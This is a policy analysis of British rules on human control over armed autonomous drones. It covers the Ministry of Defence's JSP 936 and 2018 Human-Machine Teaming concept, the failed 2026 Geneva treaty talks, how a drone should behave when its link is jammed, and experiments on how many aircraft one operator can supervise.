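If the aircraft fires within preset limits, whoever sets the limits has to judge distinction, proportionality and precaution in advance for every attack that might follow. Distinction then depends heavily on how well the software recognises the target, which testers can measure to some extent. Proportionality is harder to judge because it depends on who is near the target at the time. A commander who authorises attacks within an area of farmland at dawn doesn't know where the farmers will be at noon. Precaution is harder still because a person or a system has to detect that circumstances have changed.

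Preset limits can therefore replace a person at the moment of firing only while the judgement behind them remains correct. They work for the ministry's ship because a hypersonic missile carries no civilians, the defence lasts seconds, and little at sea will change in that time. They might work for an aircraft that attacks warships in a part of the ocean closed to other traffic. They work badly for an aircraft that searches populated land for hours, even if its recognition software never makes a mistake.

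The ministry has also changed its account of who is responsible afterwards. In 2011 it held that legal responsibility remained with the last person to issue the command authorising the activity, and that designers had met their responsibilities once the authorities certified the aircraft. By 2017 it said responsibility might also lie with the government and the chain of command. Under JSP 936, the operator is not solely responsible for how an AI system behaves, and the ministry must identify people responsible for each contributing factor, such as the correctness of its training data.

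If an aircraft mistakes a school bus for a launcher because of poor training data, it would be unfair to blame only the officer who drew the box. But a war crime generally requires intent or something close to it, and each person in a long chain may have made only a small, innocent mistake. The 2011 note had already raised the question of whether a programmer could be guilty of a war crime because of a system error, and where the intent would lie. JSP 936 makes it easier to find out who did what, but it cannot make any of them criminally liable.

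### The House of Lords inquiry

A House of Lords committee on AI in weapon systems addressed the problem of definitions in its report, *Proceed with Caution*, published in December 2023. The committee was surprised that the government had no working definition of an autonomous weapon system. It thought a lasting definition was possible, and that without one Britain would struggle to make sensible policy or take a full part in international talks. It also wanted human control built in at every stage of a system's life, especially when the system selects and attacks targets.

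Ministry officials had told the committee that a narrow definition could soon go out of date and hinder international discussions. Palantir, an American company that sells AI software to armed forces, argued in its evidence that a definition based on what a weapon does, rather than on its components, would not easily go out of date. Palantir has a commercial interest in the rules, but many people who want them tightened agree with it on this point. A functional description such as "select and engage" fits the imagined aircraft equally well whether it runs on hand-written rules or a neural network.

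In its *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee*, the UK government welcomed the committee's "thorough and thought-provoking analysis" and referred the committee to its own 2022 strategy and policy. It declined to adopt a definition and argued that existing law already prohibited the conduct that worried the committee.

That reply came in February 2024. Nine months later, JSP 936 included a working description of an autonomous system for the ministry's staff. The description covers autonomous systems in general, not weapons in particular, and the ministry limited it to the purposes of that document. Even so, it weakens the argument that the subject moves too fast to define. The ministry reviews JSP 936 at least every two years, and it could revise a definition of autonomous weapons in the same way.

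### Doctrine and ministers in 2026

The official page for the withdrawn manual *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (JDP 0-30.2)* (2017) directs readers to *UK Air Power* (JDP 0-30), the doctrine for all air operations. This fits the ministry's 2017 view that the principles for crewed aircraft also apply to large uncrewed ones. For an aircraft that can choose its own targets, the detailed requirements on human control now come from the 2022 policy and JSP 936, which also apply to ships and office software. The 2022 policy does not repeat the "absolute guarantee" of 2017.

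Drone Wars UK's *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes* (2026) records that Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister over the summer, and that Wes Streeting became the third defence secretary in a few months. Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, put the new government's allocation for autonomous systems at more than $6.6 billion by 2030. They also describe an agreement with Ukraine that lets Britain train military AI on battlefield data, and call for mandatory testing and more openness about how the armed forces use military AI.

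Much of the pressure on human control now comes from the wish to attack faster. The ministry is building a "digital targeting web" to connect sensors, commanders and weapons. The UK Government's *Digital Targeting Web Challenge Book 2026* (2026), which sets out problems for industry to solve, includes "Assume automation; prove trust" among its guiding criteria. Designers are to plan for operations at machine speed, with audit trails that nobody can alter. People still have a role. POST, Parliament's science and technology office, describes a hypothetical attack in which a ship's sensors detect drones heading for an island base and the data passes automatically to a headquarters, where human "deciders" confirm the threat. They may have only seconds to do so as the drones approach.

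Outside experts disagree about how much this matters. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries*, an August 2026 study by the London defence institute RUSI, recommends delegating authority so that forces can attack quickly and on a large scale, while keeping strong legal and ethical safeguards. *Autonomous military targeting* (Overton, 2026), an article for the charity Action on Armed Violence, is more critical. Besides raising concerns about human control, Overton says that the ministry does not record civilian harm. If he is right, the ministry will struggle to learn whether its form of human involvement protects civilians.

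Ministers' language has remained general. In October 2026 a Conservative MP asked how Britain was working with other countries to regulate military AI. Uma Kumaran, a Foreign Office minister, replied that Britain promoted the "safe, legal and ethical" development and use of AI, had co-sponsored a UN resolution on military AI, and was working with NATO and others to understand the risks and find practical ways to reduce them (UK Parliament, *Armed Conflict*, 2026). She did not mention autonomous weapons, human control or a treaty.

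### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. In its 2022 policy, Britain called the convention's group of experts its primary forum on the subject. It preferred to build norms and "positive obligations", meaning agreed practices that show how states can use autonomy lawfully. It also wanted states to agree on which characteristics would make a weapon unable to comply with the law. Britain did not propose a ban, though such a list could easily become the core of one.

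The convention's parties met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 to consider a possible basis for an instrument on these weapons, as Travers (2026) had explained beforehand in *Regulating 'Killer Robots'*. More than a hundred states wanted new law. Seven of them, including Austria, Brazil and Ireland, pushed for a binding treaty to be negotiated within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises *Guardian* reporting.

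The UN arms conference ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. All 128 parties have to agree, and Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report, according to Løvold's report from the conference, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). After an all-night session the parties agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling its content or legal status. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes the outcome to Russian and American opposition.

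The result barely changes the British position, since a non-binding instrument about good practice is close to what Britain proposed in 2022. But it also shows the disadvantage of choosing this forum, because any norm Britain hopes to establish there needs Russia's consent too.

### Flexible wording or a binding rule

Supporters of flexible wording can point to how armed forces control weapons in practice. A person's control over an attack begins long before firing, with the choice of target, weapon, place and time. *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof, 2018) examined human control across the military targeting process, of which firing is only a small part. Everyone could accept a rule about the moment of firing, but it might protect nobody if the person who approves the shot has ten seconds and a blurred picture. Such a rule could also leave a ship's crew defenceless against a fast missile.

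Flexible wording may also be easier for allies to share. An article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, treats the American and British formulas as different policies based on the same law. The ministry argued in 2022 that new technology might make a treaty based on technical definitions redundant, or that states might find ways round it.

One argument for a binding rule is that, under the British policy, the ministry that wants a weapon also judges whether the human involvement suits the context. The ministry can also change the policy's wording without a vote in Parliament, as it did in 2022. Since 2017 the policy has moved from an absolute guarantee of human control to a standard that depends on circumstances, while repeating the same sentence about fully autonomous weapons. Each change had a reasonable explanation, which makes a gradual weakening hard to resist. A treaty would be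 harder to reinterpret under wartime pressure.

In Stop Killer Robots' *RevCon Press release Sat 21st*, the campaign's director, Nicole van Rooijen, argued that delay puts civilians at risk because armies are already using autonomous weapons. Cole and Wilkinson cite a Russian drone that killed three Ukrainian civilians in July 2026, reportedly the first documented case in Ukraine of civilian deaths from a weapon with no human involvement. The case shows that the danger is real, but it is weaker evidence for a treaty, because Russia blocked the negotiations and might well have ignored any treaty that resulted.

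Flexible wording makes sense for a ship's missile defences, where requiring human approval for every shot would be a bad rule. It makes much less sense for an aircraft that looks for targets over land, where the judgement behind preset limits can go out of date within minutes. Britain could treat the two differently without Russia's agreement. JSP 936 already names area, time and function as ways to constrain a system, so the ministry could publish the largest area and longest time in which it would ever let an aircraft search and fire without asking a person, and the kinds of ground over which it would never allow this.

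## The Ministry of Defence's 2018 concept of human-machine teams

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Human-Machine Teaming* (2018), or Joint Concept Note 1/18, is the fullest official British guidance on which jobs to give an aircraft and which to leave to people. A policy on human control sets limits on what designers may build but is less help with this choice. The ministry argued that military advantage would go to the side that best combined people and machines, which might not be the side with the newest or most expensive technology. The note covers everything from palm-sized drones to headquarters software and only occasionally discusses armed aircraft, so readers have to work out much of its advice on them from general principles.

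### A guide to planning until 2035

A concept note guides planners but, unlike JSP 936, is not binding. According to the ministry's collection page, *Strategic and Joint Capability Concepts*, such papers are meant to "inform and influence" policy, force design and equipment development. The 2018 note looked ahead to 2035. In May 2026 its official page, *Human-Machine Teaming (JCN 1/18)* (2018), carried no notice of withdrawal.

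The ministry expected uncrewed systems to develop in three overlapping phases. In the "augment" phase, they add a little to existing forces. People still operate most of them remotely, and software helps with narrow jobs such as recognising faces. In the "parallel" phase, they work alongside older equipment as equals. In the "supersede" phase, they make some of that equipment obsolete. One example was an uncrewed combat aircraft that reacts faster than a human and has more endurance. The ministry gave no dates because it thought progress would probably be exponential, which would make the timing impossible to predict.

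The 2018 concept took naval aviation as its model. In 1914 aircraft were slow and lightly armed, and navies used them mainly to scout and to direct the fire of ships' guns. Between the wars most naval investment still went into battleships, yet by 1941 aircraft carriers dominated war at sea.

The analogy fits the change in equipment better than the change in people's authority. Carrier aircraft replaced the battleship's guns, but people still chose where to drop the bombs. If an uncrewed fighter wins by reacting faster than people can, waiting for a person to approve each shot would remove that advantage. The ministry expected people to oversee such fights by watching for unexpected behaviour and intervening when the machines could not handle events, which puts people on the loop rather than in it. It thought machines would dominate mainly in simple areas that contained only combatants.

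### Which jobs suit a machine

The ministry offered a rule of thumb for dividing work between people and machines. The more clearly someone can write down a task's rules, measures of success and features to look for, the better a machine is likely to do it. The mental effort a task takes is a poor guide to whether a machine can do it. Software can do much of the work of accountants and lawyers who review documents, but waiting on tables has proved difficult to automate.

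In 2018 the ministry thought computers were good at searching structured data, at counting and classifying, and at predictable mechanical work, including flying. It considered them worse at interpreting images and sounds, predicting human behaviour and handling objects delicately, because software struggles with uncertainty and ambiguity. A soldier storming a building may have to tell a combatant from a child who has picked up a gun, and the ministry expected people to remain better at such judgements for a long time.

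Under this rule, software flies and navigates an armed aircraft and does most of the searching. People handle cases like the one in which a Reaper pilot had clearance to shoot a man in a compound but decided he was a farmer.

But the ministry warned that designers who automate whatever they can and leave the rest to people will build systems that are cheap but fragile. Automated systems often fail abruptly in conditions their designers did not plan for, or pass the problem at the worst moment to someone who has not been paying attention. People also lose skills they don't practise. The ministry gave the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447 as an example.

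People concentrate badly when they only monitor a system, and much better when they are searching for something or looking for anomalies. A mission operator who spends six hours waiting for a request to fire is therefore in a poor state to judge it. Having the operator help with the search may be worthwhile even if the software could manage without them.

The ministry's main example of human-machine teamwork came from chess. In a 2005 tournament open to any combination of people and computers, two amateurs using three computers beat grandmasters who also had computers. Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, attributed the win to their better process for coaching the machines. This was weak evidence for a plan that ran to 2035. According to a footnote in the ministry's note, DeepMind's AlphaZero program learned chess at the highest level in four hours by playing itself. Chess programs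 are now so strong that a human partner adds little. This fits the ministry's own rule of thumb, since few activities have clearer rules than chess. The argument for keeping people in decisions to attack has to rest on context and responsibility instead.

### Mission command and variable autonomy

Under mission command, a commander tells subordinates what to achieve and why, then leaves them to decide how. The Ministry of Defence adapted this for a force with many machines and few people. Commanders would continually adjust how much each machine did by itself, balancing the risk against gains in speed, numbers and precision. People would remain responsible for assessing that risk, because it depends on context.

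This requires variable autonomy, a principle BAE had already adopted for Taranis. The ministry wanted it mainly to save human attention, which trials with several aircraft had shown to run out quickly. Operators could leave low-risk tasks to the machines and concentrate on ambiguous ones, provided that automatic alerts called them back early enough to understand the problem and act.

In an annex, the ministry recommended treating autonomy as a matter of degree that can differ between functions. It found no agreed boundary between automatic and autonomous systems. Even a landmine can count as autonomous in a technical sense, though no machine yet does in an ethical or legal sense. Grading each function separately also avoids the weakness of the Royal Air Force's four-level scale. An operator could let the aircraft from our earlier example choose its own route across the sea, allow it only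 to report contacts once it reached farmland, and take over the camera when it found a possible missile launcher.

The comparison with mission command is limited because a human subordinate who understands the purpose of an order can report that it no longer makes sense. The ministry accepted that a machine facing an unexpected enemy move would have no initiative. Raising its level of autonomy lets it do more without human approval, but does not improve how well it interprets the commander's intent.

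Linking autonomy to workload also carries a danger. Operators will most want to delegate when they are overloaded, which is when they are least able to judge whether delegating is safe. The ministry's safeguard was to hand over the lower-risk tasks, but it did not expressly bar operators from delegating weapon release. Designers could prevent this by making permission to fire a separate setting that the operator cannot change in flight.

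### A shared pool of aircraft

An aircraft that only one operator can control is of little use when that operator is in the wrong place to act on a target. The Ministry of Defence proposed a pool of uncrewed systems that many people could use. Whoever understood the situation best would take control of the most suitable system and release any they no longer needed. Controls would be simple and common to all types, so people would not have to retrain for each one, and an "asset owner" would keep track of which systems were on loan.

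Preset limits would restrict what each borrower could do. In the ministry's example, a watchkeeper in an operations room should not be able to fly a complex aircraft but might, with permission, briefly aim its camera to show the pilot a target.

Reaper crews already handed over aircraft in flight, but to other trained crews. In a shared pool, the next user might be an officer with a patrol under fire. The officer knows which house the shots are coming from. But unless the system passes on the previous operator's observations with the controls, the officer may not know that children went into the house an hour earlier.

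The note leaves open whether the officer given the controls would also be given the authority to fire. Separating the two seems safer. The officer could direct the camera and request an attack, and a named commander with access to the aircraft's recordings would decide whether to allow it.

### "The illusion of a human made decision"

The ministry's most important warning for anyone who approves attacks is that AI may create "the illusion of a human made decision" if it filters information so that only one choice looks rational.

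Suppose the aircraft looking for launchers sends its operator a cropped picture, the label "missile launcher, 94%", a recommended weapon and a warning that the vehicle will be gone in two minutes. The operator can refuse but has been given no reason to. They can't see the house just outside the picture, and they aren't told that the software classed the same vehicle as a mobile crane ten minutes earlier. The operator approves without this information, and the log records a human decision.

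This differs from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, because here even a careful operator would find nothing wrong with the message. Training the operator to be more sceptical would therefore not help much. The operator needs a wider picture, the evidence against the match and enough control of the camera to look for themselves.

The Ministry of Defence called for standards, certification and ways to demonstrate meaningful human accountability, but did not suggest how to detect whether operators approve targets too readily. Testers could include wrong targets in a trial and count how often operators refuse them. If operators approve nearly all of them, requiring their permission provides little protection.

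However, people also need the data filtered for them. The ministry noted that one Reaper flight already produced between 20 and 40 laptops' worth of data, more than anyone could look at. In the same note, it envisaged software that would filter, combine and classify everything reaching a headquarters and show commanders only the useful parts. The operator needs to be able to recover what the software left out, which takes time and a good radio link.

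### Why permission needs a link

Steering an aircraft remotely requires a continuous signal in both directions. An aircraft that can carry out a general instruction needs much less communication, which the Ministry of Defence saw as one of the main attractions of automation. It gave the example of an order to watch an area, report enemy units and otherwise stay silent, apart from a status update every three days. Such an aircraft uses little bandwidth, and jamming is less likely to stop it. The ministry added that the more people trust the AI, the less connectivity they will demand.

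The argument holds for flying and searching, but a person's approval to fire still has to reach the aircraft. An enemy is likely to jam hardest around whatever it most wants to protect, so the link may be weakest when the aircraft finds its target.

Sending a permission takes far less capacity than sending the evidence for it. If jamming left the aircraft with ten kilobits a second, an encrypted "yes" of a thousand bits would take a tenth of a second to arrive, but a 500-kilobyte picture would take nearly seven minutes. Designers will be tempted to send a label and a position instead. The ministry wanted uncrewed systems to report this way, with brief descriptions rather than streams of data, but a brief description can easily create the illusion that a person has made a decision. The aircraft must also be able to distinguish a real approval from a forged one, because an enemy that can jam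 a signal may also be able to imitate it.

### If the link fails before approval

The ministry's 2018 note did not settle what an aircraft should do if its link fails after it has found what looks like a launcher and requested permission. Three rules are plausible.

| Rule | What a person has decided | What the enemy gains by jamming | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold, then return | Not to attack without approval | Protection for the target | The launcher escapes or fires |
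| Attack only within limits approved beforehand | Which target, or which kind of target, where and until when | Nobody can withdraw the approval | The situation changes after the approval |
| Continue alone | Only to send the aircraft | Nobody can correct its choices | It attacks the wrong target |

An aircraft that holds might circle for a set time, much like a Reaper that had lost its link, or fly clear of the jamming to ask again. An enemy could then protect a launcher cheaply with a jammer. This rule can also lead to deaths, because the launcher may fire at a city while the aircraft waits.

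A commander can approve limits beforehand in two different ways. The commander may have examined a particular launcher and approved an attack within ten minutes, provided that it stays where it is and no other vehicle comes near. If the link then fails, the aircraft carries out a decision someone made about a specific target. Alternatively, the commander may have approved attacks on any launcher in a large area until dawn. Nobody has then seen the target, and the weaknesses of preset limits apply in full. In both cases, an attack may go ahead after a ceasefire because word of it did not reach the aircraft. An enemy might also put a decoy beside a school and jam the link to provoke an attack.

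Continuing alone is the hardest rule to defeat by jamming, but it is also the hardest to justify, because the enemy would in effect decide when human control ended by switching on a jammer. Without limits that suit the context, it would also breach the British policy of 2022.

Holding or returning is the better default, especially over populated land. There is a good case for letting the aircraft finish an attack on a target that a commander has already examined, if the approval expires within minutes. Approval for a whole class of targets is best limited to places such as a closed area of sea. The commander has to choose the rule before take-off, because nobody will be able to send the aircraft instructions when the rule applies.

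### Narrow AI and the AI of 2026

The Ministry of Defence limited its argument to an era of narrow AI, which it defined as AI optimised for specific tasks. General AI, by contrast, could work on any problem without modification and do everything a human brain can do, just as well. The ministry wrote that its assumptions and deductions would no longer be valid "when, or if, we approach" the era of general AI.

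The leading models of 2026 fit neither definition. They interpret pictures and speech, write software, plan from ordinary language and solve problems they were not specifically trained to solve. They are clearly not narrow, but they do not yet do everything as well as a person. The ministry's wording refers to approaching general AI as well as reaching it, so planners have good reason to re-examine the note now.

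AI has largely overcome some of the weaknesses the ministry listed in 2018. One was understanding a busy road, and driverless taxis now carry passengers through several cities. Another was interpreting images, although the ministry acknowledged even then that machines were beating people at some kinds of image recognition. AI also copes far better with unfamiliar problems than it did in 2018.

Deception is still a problem. The ministry reproduced a well-known example in which changes invisible to the eye made an image classifier label a panda as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. Models have improved, but an enemy will keep looking for paint, decoys or false signals that fool the model on a particular aircraft.

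Software's ability to judge context is harder to assess. A current model can reason well about a situation that someone describes to it, but an aircraft has only the information that its sensors and databases provide. Better reasoning cannot reveal a family inside a building if nobody saw them enter. People have the same limitation, as the RAF's strike on two pickup trucks in 2011 showed. The most capable models also run on large computers on the ground, which an aircraft can reach only through the link that the enemy is jamming. Specialised software can be much smaller. The ministry cited a program that beat American fighter pilots in simulated combat using no more processing power than a $35 computer provides. Onboard software may therefore be excellent at tactics long before it is equally good at making judgements about civilians.

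The ministry also suggested that some highly automated weapons might one day comply with the laws on distinction and proportionality better than people do, and that a state might then find it difficult to justify not using them. That would undermine the claim that people should approve attacks because they have better judgement. A person might still have to answer for the attack, but a government that required human approval of every shot would need to explain why accountability could not rest with whoever authorised the mission.

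### What later work changed

By 2024 the ministry was describing human and machine decisions as points on a sliding scale. How much to leave to the machine would depend on factors such as time, risk, law and trust. The ministry also gave more attention to the difficulty of explaining an AI system's answer, and to who would take the blame for a bad one.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Developing Command and Control* (September 2025) lists the 2018 note among the documents that underpin it. It covers only the period to about 2030, because the ministry thought rapid change would probably invalidate assumptions about later years. It keeps a person in overall control and accountable, and describes military decision-making by autonomous systems alone as an "unlikely (and unwanted)" legal outcome.

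The biggest change is in the ministry's view of ambiguity, which in 2018 it treated as a weakness of machines and a reason to rely on people. In 2025 it wanted AI tools to help people make sense of ambiguity "at machine speeds". It also proposed software that would follow a planning discussion, point out inconsistencies in people's reasoning and raise relevant law and policy. This partly reverses the roles, since the machine would also check the person. It could help with the illusion of a decision if the software presents reasons against an attack, but it could make matters worse if the same system both proposes the target and counters the operator's doubts.

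The 2025 concept also deals more directly with poor communications. The Ministry of Defence wants ways of working that can continue with intermittent data, and regular exercises in using them. It also wants a "last system standing" for messages, which would prevent a sender from later denying an order. Such a system would suit a short permission to fire, but not the images used to make that decision.

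These ideas now feed into the digital targeting web. POST expected the web's first elements in 2026. One of the UK Government's six challenges for industry is to provide the web "at the edge", among units far from headquarters. In November 2026, Noah Sylvia judged the concept strong in RUSI's *The UK's Digital Targeting Web*, but thought its success would depend on organisations and trust as well as technology.

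None of this work provides a rule for an armed aircraft that has lost contact. The 2025 concept lists command arrangements for targeting as a possible subject for further study but does not commit to that study.

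## Experiments on how many aircraft one person can supervise

A mission operator's span of control is the number of aircraft they can direct effectively at once. It varies greatly with what the operator has to do for the aircraft. In experiments since 2003, single operators have monitored the health of 15 aircraft, managed the missions and cameras of only three, and sent a swarm of about 100 robots through a mock town. Hardly any of these experiments measured how many attacks one person can properly judge, which matters most for an armed aircraft that must have a person's authorisation to fire.

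### The fan-out formula

Researchers who study how people work with robots have a simple way to estimate span of control, which they call fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, derived it from two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot can work unattended before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person needs to bring the robot back to that level, which includes working out what is wrong and deciding what to do. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, give the formula in this form:

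number of aircraft = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If an aircraft can fly unattended for 120 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of attention, the formula gives 120 / 30 + 1, or five aircraft. After attending to the first, the operator spends 30 seconds on each of the other four and returns to the first just as its 120 seconds run out. The "+ 1" counts the aircraft the operator is attending to while the other four fly unattended.

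Olsen and Goodrich originally wrote the formula with "interaction effort" instead of time, because most of the effort is mental and nobody can observe exactly when a person starts thinking about a robot. They expected this effort to grow as the operator took on more robots. The operator has to choose which robot to help, understand its situation, plan a solution and turn the plan into commands. Olsen and Goodrich thought that understanding each new situation was probably the biggest limit on fan-out, however capable the robots were.

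Neglect time also depends on how much the operator trusts the robot and how fast the robot moves. A person who distrusts a robot will check on it early, which shortens its neglect time. A robot that moves at half speed takes longer to run into trouble, so its neglect time goes up even though it gets less done.

Each aircraft in the example takes 30 seconds of the operator's time out of every 150, or a fifth, so five aircraft would also keep the operator busy every second. Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which people performed much worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. The operator would stay below that level with three aircraft (60%) but exceed it with four (80%).

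### Time spent waiting

People solve complex problems one at a time, so an aircraft in trouble may have to wait. The operator may be busy with another aircraft or may not have noticed the problem. Cummings and Mitchell therefore added waiting time to the formula:

number of aircraft = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each aircraft in the example also waits 30 seconds for attention, the estimate falls from five aircraft to three (120 / 60 + 1).

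The correction is rough because it counts some time twice. Time is lost when an operator fails to notice a problem, but when one aircraft queues behind another, the operator is working, and the formula counts the same seconds as attention to one aircraft and as waiting for the other. Cummings and Mitchell meant the correction only as a more cautious upper limit. By contrast, *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* reports simulations of robots surveying an area in which the largest team one person could manage was always at least as large as the ordinary fan-out estimate. Its size depended on how much the times varied and on the order in which the person helped the robots. A surveying robot can usually wait without much harm, but an aircraft that waits near an air-defence site may be shot down.

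Recent work suggests another reason why the ordinary formula gives too high a number. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) separates how long a robot can work by itself from how long a person believes it can. In the paper's experiment, the two most common fan-out models both overestimated how many robots people managed. The further a person's belief was from the robot's real ability, the further the number managed fell below the maximum. For example, an operator who checks a reliable aircraft every minute wastes much of the time it could fly unattended.

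### What the formula leaves out

Fan-out is based on averages, so it ignores emergencies that happen at the same time. Suppose each of six aircraft works for about two hours before it requests a decision on a target, and each decision takes ten minutes. By the basic formula, one operator can supervise 13 aircraft, so six should be easily manageable. But when a request arrives, there is about a one-in-three chance that the operator is already examining a target for another aircraft. This assumes that requests are independent, whereas in a war they would tend to arrive together, because several aircraft may find the same convoy or come under attack at once.

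The formula also treats any reduction in interaction time as an improvement. That makes sense when the operator is giving an aircraft a new route. But if the operator approved each target in five seconds instead of ten minutes, the formula would give a span of control of more than 1,400 aircraft, even though the operator would not have looked properly at any target.

Both versions assume similar aircraft doing independent tasks. An attack often breaks this assumption, for example when one aircraft has to keep its camera on the target while another fires.

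### Four armed aircraft and a 30-second veto

Cummings and Mitchell used a simulated attack on enemy air defences to test the effect of waiting. Twelve people each supervised four armed aircraft, which had routes and targets but needed help when plans changed. Nine were officers or in officer training, and nine had some pilot experience, but none had operated a drone on real missions. After about two hours of training, each person completed two half-hour sessions, one with seven changes of plan and one with 13.

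The researchers gave different participants different amounts of help from the software.

| Version | What the software did | What the operator did |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Listed targets, times and the next expected action in a table | Compared schedules, replanned, armed and fired |
| Passive | Showed the same information as a coloured timeline | Did the same work with clashes easier to see |
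| Active | Highlighted busy periods ahead and recommended changes | Accepted or ignored the advice, replanned, armed and fired |
| Superactive | Armed and fired by itself after 30 seconds' notice | Replanned, and could veto arming or firing |

Most of the waiting time (63% in the easier session and 72% in the harder one) occurred because operators didn't realise that an aircraft needed them. Some operators forgot to fire and left an aircraft circling. Others let an aircraft fly into a danger area without trying to redirect it.

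The software's advice made matters worse for some operators. In the active version, operators with nothing urgent to do became fixated on removing busy periods from the schedule. Following a recommendation could solve one clash but create another, and meanwhile they lost track of the aircraft.

When Cummings and Mitchell put the measured waiting times into the formula for the harder session, the predicted span of control fell by 36% to 67%, depending on the version. The drop was smallest in the superactive version, where the human was on the loop for firing. Even there, operators had to notice when a plan no longer worked.

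Only three people used each version, so the percentages are uncertain. The experiment is also better evidence about attention than about decisions to attack. The software fired if the aircraft was armed, over the correct target and within its time window, and the operator was responsible for judging whether the attack was appropriate. Cummings and Mitchell measured delays, but not how often operators allowed an attack they should have vetoed.

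### Watching aircraft and working with them

Even a second aircraft makes a difference when the operator does most of the work. *Using Interference Models to Predict Performance in a Multiple-Task UAV Environment* (Wickens, Dixon and Chang, 2003) tested 24 pilots flying one simulated aircraft and then two at once. The pilots had to visit ten locations and report what was there, look for other targets along the way and monitor the aircraft's systems. At the time, the US Army used a team of four for its Hunter and Shadow drones, but it planned to merge the jobs of pilot and camera operator and then give that person several aircraft.

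Pilots did worse on all three tasks with two aircraft than with one. Automating the flight path reduced this drop in performance, as did presenting some information by sound. Sound worked especially well for warnings of system failures, because pilots could hear them while looking at something else.

With better displays, one person can monitor many more aircraft than that. In *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016) studied five reservists who had operated military drones for four to seven years. At first, the operators checked the health of five simulated aircraft against a paper list, using a screen that showed only one aircraft at a time. They took five minutes to check each aircraft and an average of 13 minutes to find the source of a fault, and they couldn't imagine adding a sixth aircraft.

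The researchers then displayed all the aircraft together and marked each reading as normal, a warning or a fault. The time per aircraft fell to two minutes, and operators noticed a fault after about five seconds on average. Doubling the number of aircraft to ten made little difference. The new display did not help operators spot an aircraft straying from its route or trace a fault to its source. Across their studies, Porat and colleagues found that an experienced operator could supervise up to 15 aircraft but manage the missions and cameras of no more than three.

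The UK Ministry of Defence reports that its Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) and QinetiQ found a similar limit in trials in 2016. Operators could actively work with four or five systems at once, provided that none needed concentrated attention. They could sustain watching video from four drones circling areas of interest. Flying one drone through difficult terrain while avoiding threats took all of an operator's attention, and the operator then ignored the other drones, deliberately or not. The ministry doesn't give the number of participants or their error rates, so the finding is useful but doesn't establish a precise limit.

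That condition is hard to meet on an armed mission. Four aircraft searching empty countryside might be easy to supervise until one finds a vehicle parked beside a house. The operator then has to study the image from that aircraft closely, and their effective span of control drops to one. Variable autonomy can help if the other three aircraft can safely carry on without supervision, but not if one of them also finds a target.

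### False alarms multiply with the number of aircraft

An operator with many aircraft has to rely on alerts, and the number of false alerts rises with the number of aircraft. If each aircraft produces one false alert an hour, an operator with four aircraft gets one every 15 minutes, and an operator with twenty gets one every three minutes.

Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005), in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, tested software that monitored an aircraft's systems for the pilot. One group had no such software, another had software that was always right, and two had software that was right only 60% of the time. When the software gave many false alerts, pilots did worse at the task it was meant to help with. People become less willing to act on warnings they have learned to doubt. When software misses faults, people go back to checking the instruments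 themselves, which uses up the time automation was meant to save.

The UK Ministry of Defence, drawing on related work by Dixon and Wickens, warned in 2018 that operators quickly lose trust in unreliable machines if the machines greatly outnumber them. This distrust then increases the operators' workload. An aircraft searching for missile launchers could cause this problem by reporting too many cranes and lorries. Setting the software to report fewer objects would give the operator more time to check each one, but the software might then leave out a real launcher. The opposite danger is automation bias, where the operator trusts the software too much, and it becomes more likely when the software is nearly always right.

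### One order for 80 aircraft, 80 decisions about targets

Some experiments have given one person far more than four or five machines to supervise. The Ministry of Defence reported in 2018 that operators could effectively control swarms of 80 or more drones if the swarm appeared to them as a single object. It cited *Scaling-up Human Control for Large UAV Teams* (Lewis, Polvichai and colleagues, 2006), on wide area search munitions, a cross between a drone and a missile. Planners had imagined using up to 1,000 of these cheap aircraft in a massed attack on mobile missile launchers.

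One operator can plausibly direct the movement of 80 aircraft because they don't steer each one. They draw an area on a map, and the aircraft divide the work among themselves. Sycara and Lewis, in *Human Control Strategies for Multi-Robot Teams*, distinguish tasks by how the operator's effort grows with the number of aircraft. Ordering a swarm to search an area takes the same effort for eight aircraft as for 80. Approving targets takes effort in proportion to the number of aircraft, because someone has to look at what each has found. Effort grows faster still if the operator must personally coordinate the aircraft. In an attack timed to arrive from several directions at once, for example, delaying one aircraft means changing the plans for the others.

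Other experiments fit this explanation. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood had people assign goals to individual simulated robots in a search, and adding robots beyond about eight brought little benefit. But *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014), which studied large swarms of very simple robots, found no such limit for some tasks.

In its OFFSET programme, DARPA, the US defence research agency, tested large swarms outdoors at army training sites built to resemble towns. In the final exercise, in 2021, one commander directed a swarm of about 100 air and ground robots. Julie Adams, a roboticist at Oregon State University, and her colleagues estimated that the commander's workload often exceeded their threshold for overload, but the commander still completed the missions. The result is strong evidence that one person can direct the movement of a large swarm in a realistic setting,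 though it does not show that the same person could have judged whether each of 100 attacks should go ahead.

People can also improve on a swarm's own decisions. Sycara and Lewis had 32 participants guide swarms to collect information that appeared at random places, and compared the results with those of an algorithm designed for the task. The algorithm did better in open spaces, but people did better among obstacles and walls if they could select groups of robots and tell them what to do. However, engineers fix a swarm's basic behaviour when they design it, so an operator may struggle to make it do anything the engineers did not foresee.

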